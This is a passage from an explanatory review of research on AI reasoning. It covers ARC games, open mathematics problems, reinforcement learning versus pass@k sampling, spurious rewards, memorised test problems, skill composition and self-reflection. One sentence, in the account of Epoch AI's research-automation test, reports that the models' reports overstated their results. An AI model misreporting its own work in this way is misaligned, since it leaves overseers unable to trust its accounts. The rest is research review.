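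The contest entries provide a partial check, because their makers have to publish their methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents try a few actions at a time and write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. They learn a new game only through these files and the text in their context, since the model's parameters don't change in response to the test games. The system scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard, which makes it less likely that only a huge, specially trained model can learn such games. The result isn't a clean test, because one of the selected entries switched after six hours to parameters that Frieder had trained by reinforcement learning, and Alibaba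 hasn't published everything that went into the original model.

Astra's notes resemble the symbolic models that Gary Marcus has long called for, and the harness that had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program was very effective. But as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody built a symbolic component into Astra for this purpose. A language model wrote the symbols itself, which people who think such models can reason would also expect.

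MindTopo, the benchmark of puzzles about enclosure, order and knots, provides early evidence on Marcus's question about how robust this ability is. GPT-6 Astra solved only 17.7% of its hard planning episodes. The two benchmarks share some subject matter, because the ARC games assume that players understand holes, connections and the difference between inside and outside. A model with a general ability to plan in unfamiliar settings should not be nearly perfect on the ARC games but fail more than four fifths of MindTopo's hard planning episodes. However, those episodes may simply be harder, and the model may be particularly weak at knots.

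The most plausible reading is that Astra has learned how to learn small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. That goes well beyond reusing solutions, since the rules differ from game to game. Only OpenAI could say how much of this skill came from practice on similar games.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics avoids one difficulty with the games, because a developer can't generate and solve a thousand close copies of it. One example is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how quickly the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in the plane grows with the number of points, $n$.

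A simple way to get many such pairs is to place the points on a square grid with a spacing of one unit. Each point away from the edge then has four others at distance 1. Since every pair involves two points, a large grid has about $2n$ pairs. Shrinking the spacing to one fifth of a unit gives more. Points are then one unit apart if they are five spacings apart along a row or column, or three spacings apart in one direction and four in the other, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Each point away from the edge now has 12 others at distance 1, so a large grid has about $6n$ pairs. Erdős used facts about sums of two squares to choose spacings that give even more pairs as the grid grows.

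An OpenAI model solved the problem in May 2026, after generations of mathematicians had tried and failed. Erdős's own construction recombined known ideas by applying a fact about whole numbers to a question about distances, and sceptics can still say the same of the model's solution. But if that kind of recombination counts as pattern completion, so does much of the best human mathematics, and the term no longer distinguishes the models from people.

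The experiments on small models strengthen this reply. Those models often failed when two familiar operations appeared in a new order. However the OpenAI model did it, it assembled a long argument in which every step had to be valid, and no existing text contained the whole argument. It must therefore be far better than the small models at combining what it learned in training.

A better objection concerns selection. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving an open problem on each attempt. In 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

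$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

A company can get a correct proof from a model that fails on nearly every attempt, as long as mathematicians or a proof checker can recognise the attempt that worked. Companies can also try hundreds of problems and announce only the few they solve. This selection doesn't make a proof less correct or less new, but it means that a list of solved problems doesn't show how reliably a model would solve the next one, which is what a test of planning ability normally measures.

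Success in mathematics is also a poor predictor of success at unfamiliar games. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether loops in a network can cover every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness partly explains that low score, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The Foundation now says that the year's mathematical proofs draw on the same abilities as its games, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that a model can still be much better at proofs than at games.

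Models also did badly on a problem that a human had recently solved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their results.

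This test avoids the selection problem, because Epoch AI chose the task in advance and published the failures. It covers only one method, however, so it can't show that models are generally unable to invent things. A lack of feedback doesn't explain the failure either, since the models could measure whether each idea worked. But experiments take more time and resources than checking a proof or playing a move, and it is easier to misread their results in one's own favour.

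Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had prior knowledge of the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so the earlier models may have lacked both the idea for a method and the practical skill to make it work.

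## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

The reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model may create new abilities, or it may only make the model succeed more often at tasks the base model could already do, though rarely.

### How rewards change a model's answers

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces every step of a correct response, including useless ones. But it also makes wrong responses to the same question less probable, so a useless step that appears equally often in correct and wrong responses gains little probability overall.

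Suppose that 9% of a model's answers to a problem succeed by one method, 1% succeed by another, and the rest are wrong. A group of 16 answers has a 78% chance of including the first method and a 15% chance of including the second. Training therefore reinforces the first method more often, which makes it even more likely to appear in the next group. The model may end up solving the problem almost every time, but only by the first method.

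When a model never solves a problem, there are no successful attempts to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most need new ways of reasoning. In planning, Belcamino and colleagues' original model earned rewards so rarely that they first had to train it on correct plans.

### Counting successes over many attempts

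To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its tries will solve it at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time. If training raises its success rate on a single try to 80%, the model seems to have gained a new skill, although it could already find a solution before training.

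Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ different answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, the fraction is 56/120, so the estimate is 53%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula would give 49%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut is too low on average.

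With a large $k$, a model is also more likely to succeed by lucky guessing. Answers on the American olympiad qualifier are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Long plans, and programs that must pass many tests, are much harder to guess.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with only a few tries per problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

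In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

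After step 150, the success rate on a single try rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model could solve at all fell.

The trained models solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 2024 olympiad qualifier, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

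Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's working. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, at least one correct answer had a valid chain of thought. The same was true for five of the six hardest olympiad problems it solved. But luck can be harder to spot. In one solution they print as correct, about the possessions of 900 townspeople, the model sets up the right equation, then writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

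Later work on Qwen models found a similar pattern. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average single-try score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 38% to 55%, while its score with 64 tries stayed at 77%. The model's first calculation also varied much less between answers after training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A one-word cue can't teach a model mathematics, so the base model must already have had much of the skill.

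Yue and colleagues found that imitation, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. That doesn't settle where new skills come from, because DeepSeek-R1 developed much of its own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

The experiment in the table was also short, at 450 steps compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond its base. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues argue in a 2025 study called ProRL that it can. Liu and colleagues report that after prolonged reinforcement learning, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive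 sampling.

But more training doesn't always help. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why success over many tries can fall even while a model learns something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on fewer methods, which may make it fail on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, for 20 passes through the data. Over the last 15 passes, its single-try score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

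Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Chance could explain some of the gains, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 tries about 60% of the time and may then be solved in the next 256. A second experiment, which trained the model only on problems without a single success in eight tries, is more convincing because pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers earned a reward of −1, so the model could learn from these problems by avoiding its earlier mistakes. A fall in overall pass@256 is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

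### Random rewards and memorised problems

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, the collection of competition problems. The model initially scored 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4. The wrong and random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, and made some of them worse.

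Part of the explanation is a habit the Qwen model already had. It wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. But this can't be the full explanation. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of only 11.5 points.

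Random rewards can favour some habits over others, even though they should push each one up as often as down. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a limit in the training algorithm that discourages any token's probability from changing by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update. A token with a probability of 50% can hit this limit in both directions, but a token at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%. The limit therefore holds back only the second token's falls, so over many updates likely tokens become more likely.

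In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math 7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and gave the right answer to 2%.

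They also found that part of the apparent gain came from formatting. The base model scored much lower when its prompt used the chat format, which it hadn't learned. Training in that format brought its score back to about what it had been without the chat format.

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, the Qwen model also did better than the best of 16 answers from its base model. Sixteen tries are too few to show that the trained model could solve problems the base model couldn't, but the gain did not come from recalling published answers.

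Researchers still disagree about what causes the random-reward gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes three competing explanations: the limit on updates, memorised problems, and the strength of the original model. Some researchers calculate that the limit has too small an effect to explain the gains, and have found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens had a very different effect when the strings followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can evidently bring out useful behaviour, which random updates may then reinforce.

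Memorisation also weakens part of Yue and colleagues' case. Their base model solved 96.2% of MATH-500 with 256 tries, but a model that has memorised many of the problems will look more capable than it is, which leaves less room for training to show a gain. Memorisation doesn't account for their whole result, because they found the same pattern with Llama and in programming.

### Combining known skills

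Tasks that researchers invent avoid this difficulty. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave made-up names to 25 functions that change strings of letters. For example, "func_16" removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. Then, with the definitions hidden, they gave it problems that applied one function to the result of another and rewarded correct final answers. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

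Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Training on single functions had almost no effect on accuracy on these longer chains. Training on pairs also helped little when the model learned by imitating its own correct answers. It then solved only 15% of new pairs, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning.

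On chains of five functions, the trained model led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one try and by about 25 with 1,024, whereas extra tries had closed the gap in Yue and colleagues' tests. If reinforcement learning had only made the starting model's existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk with more tries. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because their base models could already solve most of the problems, which left little to learn.

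The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). A model that had practised the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on the string problems and 35% after it. A model that had never learned the basics failed completely, so the training taught models to combine skills they already had but didn't teach the basics.

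But the model had not fully mastered composition. It solved 64% of pairs, which would correspond to 80% accuracy per function if errors were independent. That predicts 51% on chains of three, but the model solved only 27%. Reinforcement learning may also have partly restored an earlier ability. Before it, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the composition altogether, perhaps because the first stage had drilled it on single functions. Park, Kaur and Arora also point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that studies tend to confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems, and a longer chain of functions requires both.

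Two similar experiments had less encouraging results. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve problems with three to five parts if it had first been trained on worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, although it could already do each part.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) asked open models to write programs that transform coloured grids. A model that had learned only single operations did not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Worked examples of two-step programs did teach this, but only when no single operation could do the same job. For instance, an example that flips a grid vertically and then horizontally does not help, because rotating the grid by 180 degrees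 gives the same result. Reinforcement learning after these examples added 2.1 points with 64 tries and nothing with 256 or more, and it did not help with programs of three or four steps.

What the models could do before reinforcement learning explains part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model could sometimes solve pairs of functions, so the training had successes to reinforce. Ma and Anand's model couldn't combine operations at all until it had studied examples. But this doesn't explain why the skill then spread to longer chains of functions and not to longer grid programs. The studies agree that practising each skill separately isn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practising the separate skills improves combined tasks. *OMEGA* may have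 found so little transfer to combined mathematics problems because its training never required two skills at once.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and checked every step it wrote, so they could see what it learned. The model had to shorten a string to a single letter with rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", which turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a". Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

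It did so by developing shortcuts. Early in training it mostly applied one rule at a time, but later it began to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", and reused the shortcuts that worked. The equivalent in Blocksworld would be to treat "unstack C and put it down" as one move. A version trained to copy its own successful answers also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid because it learned the mistakes in those answers along with the useful steps. Reinforcement learning filtered out more of the mistakes by comparing successes with failures.

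The base model's score of zero overstates the difference, because with a higher token limit the model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. The shortcuts were still new, because no training text contained them and the reward didn't require them. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3 4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. Its shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of circuit where training had never required them.

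### Planning and larger models

On long problems, it is hard to distinguish a new skill from more frequent success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can make complex solutions possible by improving the simpler steps in them. Suppose a plan needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole plan right about once in a million tries, so even pass@256 would be close to zero. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not have solved the whole problem.

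This kind of improvement helps only if the model knows which steps to take. Reinforcement learning made the grid-route model described earlier more stable but did not extend the range of problems it could solve, and the PDDL model still solved no problems in new domains. Both models were too small for these results to show much about what the same training does for a large reasoning model.

The limited evidence on model size doesn't support the view that reinforcement learning teaches larger models more new skills. The largest model for which Yue and colleagues give a figure has 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, its base version still outscored the version trained with reinforcement learning by about 9 points when each had 128 tries. *LUMOS* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The advantage of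 reinforcement learning shrank considerably at the largest size, which the researchers interpret as a shift from building reasoning ability to finding existing solutions more efficiently. It could also mean that larger models learn more from worked solutions.

None of these studies includes a frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their best reasoning models, so outsiders can't give GPT-6 Astra's base model a thousand tries at a planning problem and compare the results with the reasoning model's. The companies also train on far more problems than these experiments did, and they can add worked examples for problems the model never solves, where reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce.

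## What self-reflection adds

Reasoning traces are full of passages beginning with "wait" or "let me double-check", in which the model questions an earlier step and sometimes starts again. If this self-reflection catches mistakes, it could help a language model in the same way that backing out of a dead end helps a planner. Otherwise, it makes answers longer and more expensive without improving them.

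### Where "wait" comes from

The best-known example of self-reflection comes from the training of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. A partly trained version squared both sides twice, got an awkward fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and then started over. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as evidence that a model can develop advanced strategies without being taught them. R1-Zero rarely wrote "wait" early in training, but did so often after step 8,000.

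DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which may explain the timing. The company also counted ten reflective words, including "but" and "check", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. However, the answers had also grown longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of mathematics problems were eight times as long as those of its base model. A typical paragraph may therefore have contained no more of these words than before.

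The base model also wrote such passages, though rarely, before reinforcement learning made them common. When Liu and colleagues gave it 500 problems, some answers contained "Aha" or "wait", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Part of the growth in length may be a side effect of the training algorithm, which divides each answer's reward signal by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each score −0.6, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one receives, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

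Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that didn't use the word. Median accuracy gains on competition mathematics were 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 11% to 91%, and it used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. Models usually picked up the word from training text that contained reasoning traces. OLMo 3, an open model whose makers publish every stage of its training, began to use it halfway through training, when such traces entered its data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the word's frequency.

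Large gains in accuracy clearly don't depend on the word. They may still depend on checking, which a model can do without announcing it.

### Habits that training can build on

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked at behaviour instead of single words. They gave two small base models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

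The researchers suspected that Qwen had useful habits from the start, and had another model count four of them in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target to the numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before training, and its scores rose sharply as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout training.

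To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on worked examples that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying the same reinforcement learning as before. They call this first step priming. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples instead contained an empty chain of thought, or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real examples, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not produce the improvement.

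Surprisingly, examples that showed the four habits but all ended in wrong answers worked just as well as examples with correct answers. Llama learned a way of searching from them. Correctness still mattered, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only correct solutions, and this taught Llama to search successfully.

In the model primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, and subgoals and backward chaining less common. Trial and error works well in Countdown because checking a guess takes only a little arithmetic. Late in training, Qwen stopped labelling results "too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A count of reflective words would have missed this kind of checking.

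Priming with Countdown examples might have taught Llama only how to solve Countdown. The researchers therefore also trained it on ordinary mathematical web pages, which they selected for the four habits and a larger Qwen model rewrote as worked solutions. Llama again caught up with the smaller Qwen model, whereas a version trained on pages without the habits improved little. The larger Qwen model rewrote both sets of pages, so its style can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that such habits help small models learn a search puzzle, but it doesn't show how often a fully trained model corrects itself.

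### When a second look helps

Revision can mend wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on its first try, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision mends, and $q$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-q) + (1-a)r = a + (1-a)r - aq,$$

so revision helps only if $(1-a)r > aq$.

Self-reflection can lower accuracy even when a model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones. If $a = 0.7$, $r = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, a model given 1,000 problems corrects 30 of its 300 wrong answers but spoils 35 of its 700 right ones. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 69.5%. With the same $r$ and $q$, a model that starts at 40% would rise to 44%, and one that starts at 90% would drop to 86.5%.

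If $r$ and $q$ stay the same, further rounds of revision move accuracy towards $r/(r+q)$, here 67%, whatever the starting accuracy. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the higher the ratio of $r$ to $q$ must be for revision to help. A model with 95% accuracy improves only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what revision does. They collected 3,427 answers to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They used another language model to mark every possible final answer in each trace, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

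More than 90% of these reflections kept the model's existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so these models met the condition $(1-a)r > aq$, but it used a large share of the tokens, between 17% and 48%.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most reflections followed answers that were already right. For Qwen3 8B, the researchers also stopped each trace at the first answer, which saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of those first answers were wrong, so letting the model continue corrected roughly a fifth of them, after subtracting any right answers that it made wrong.

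Training on reflective traces helped mainly by improving the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after the first, second or later appearance of the correct answer, and trained two small models on the same number of tokens of each kind. Training on traces cut at the sixth appearance gave accuracy about 4 points higher than training on those cut at the first, but better reflection accounted for only 0.3 points of the gain. Adding examples of self-correction didn't make the models any better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit from reflection by 0.1.

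Reducing re-checking sometimes even improves accuracy. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) studies Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many internal sub-networks, called experts. It reports that suppressing the experts associated with planning the next stage of a reasoning trace, but only after the first answer had appeared, reduced re-checking and raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 84% to 97%. Re-checking may have spoiled some right answers or left too little room to finish. Suppressing the experts associated with reflection made traces slightly longer, so the model's expressions of doubt weren't what prolonged its reasoning.

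These measurements leave out anything that happens before the first complete answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "wait" before the model settles on an answer, which often introduce a new idea, and later uses, which mostly introduce a double-check. In planning, much of the useful revision should come early. For example, a solver that finds a block trapped after twenty moves and tries another order has corrected itself before it has a complete plan to check.

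### Models that check their own plans

Kambhampati's group doubted that language models could improve their plans by criticising them. One might expect them to, because an ordinary algorithm can check a plan much more easily than it can find one. But the group argued that if a model retrieves likely text instead of computing, the difficulty of the computation shouldn't matter, and checking may be no easier than planning.

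Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, on 100 problems of each of four kinds. These included the Game of 24, which resembles Countdown with a fixed target, and graph colouring, which means giving linked points different colours. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it in a separate request and tried again, until it approved its answer or reached 15 rounds. In other versions, a reliable program checked the answers.

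| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 separate tries, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made three of the four scores worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans for Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names. Its verdicts were still right 80% of the time, but only because most of the plans were invalid and it rejected nearly everything. In ordinary Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, GPT-4 rejected 15% of valid plans.

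A reliable checker never rejects a valid plan, so $q$ is zero and revision can't do harm. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. Their figures support this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% from separate tries, so GPT-4 could use specific, accurate criticism. It was much worse at producing such criticism, and often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held.

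Newer models don't all seem to share GPT-4's weakness at checking plans. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B was very good at checking plans but poor at working out what can never happen. At least for that model, checking is far easier than searching, as it would be for an algorithm.

### Backtracking as search

How much a planner gains from backtracking depends on how early it recognises a dead end. Suppose a problem requires ten choices between two options, and only one sequence reaches the goal. A planner that guesses and never revises has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. One that backtracks needs at most ten corrections if it notices every wrong choice immediately, but it may have to try all 1,024 sequences if it can't tell that it has gone wrong until the end.

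Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, distinguish two kinds of bad but legal action. After a *dead-end* action, no plan can reach the goal, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into the wrong corner. After a *backtracking* action, the goal is still reachable, but the best plan has to return to an earlier state. Stacking A on B too soon in the three-block problem is an example, because the hand has to take A off again. Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the hand can undo every move, so a bad action can only make the plan longer.

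Neither kind of mistake has to damage the final plan if it occurs in a chain of thought. A model can try stacking A on B in its trace, detect that B is now trapped, and leave the detour out of the plan it submits. The detour uses extra tokens but adds no moves to the plan. This works only if the model detects the problem and correctly reproduces the state it returns to.

*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) describes Countdown models that learned from failed attempts to recognise when to give up. With the same budget of about 470 tokens per puzzle, an ordinary model solved 43.1% of puzzles, one trained to back up a few steps solved 49.3%, and one trained to start afresh solved 51.5%. Because the budgets were equal, extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Swapping the two recovery methods between the trained models hardly changed their scores, so how they had learned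 to recognise failure mattered more than where they resumed.

Models can also backtrack without writing out any doubt. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason through a series of internal states instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for several steps and then switched permanently to another. In 72% of these switches, it abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, so at most 28% of the abandoned answers were right, compared with 52% of the final ones. The switches therefore corrected more answers than they spoiled, though the questions weren't planning problems.

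Letting a model undo moves doesn't always help. In the spatial puzzles of *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models act one step at a time. Allowing them to take moves back raised the scores of several weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 points, but lowered those of stronger ones such as GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo 3.1 32B by 1.8 to 5.8. This would be expected if revision mostly harms models that are already right. But the stronger models rarely took moves back, so undoing correct moves may not explain their losses. They had also lost accuracy when asked for separate steps instead of a single answer, so the unfamiliar procedure may have distracted them.

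These experiments show that backtracking can be real search, and that its value depends on how well a model evaluates its own position. None of them adds or removes reflection in a frontier model solving PDDL problems.

### When models check and when they don't

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, including verification, backtracking and awareness of one's own limits. In the revised version, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify these elements in 192,212 traces, mostly from open models. They also gave 30 problems to models and people, and recorded the people thinking aloud.

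On these shared problems, verification took up a 71% smaller share of the models' reasoning when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This fits the idea that checking prevents mistakes, but problems that are easy to check may also be easy to solve. Such correlations can be misleading. In the larger collection, for example, backtracking was associated with failure on problems with a standard procedure, perhaps because models backtrack when they have already made a mistake.

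The models checked their work much less on loosely defined problems, such as analysing a complicated case, than on problems with clear goals and methods. People checked about equally often on both kinds, and paid more attention to their goals and their own limits when the problem was vague. The researchers suggest that models learn to check on problems where training can verify the answer. If so, planning problems should prompt more checking than most tasks, because they have exact goals and rules.

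More checking doesn't always improve reasoning, though, because it can't replace a better way of seeing the problem. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a study in which one person solved a chequerboard problem with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates one by one and repeatedly checking its work, before it found a similar idea.

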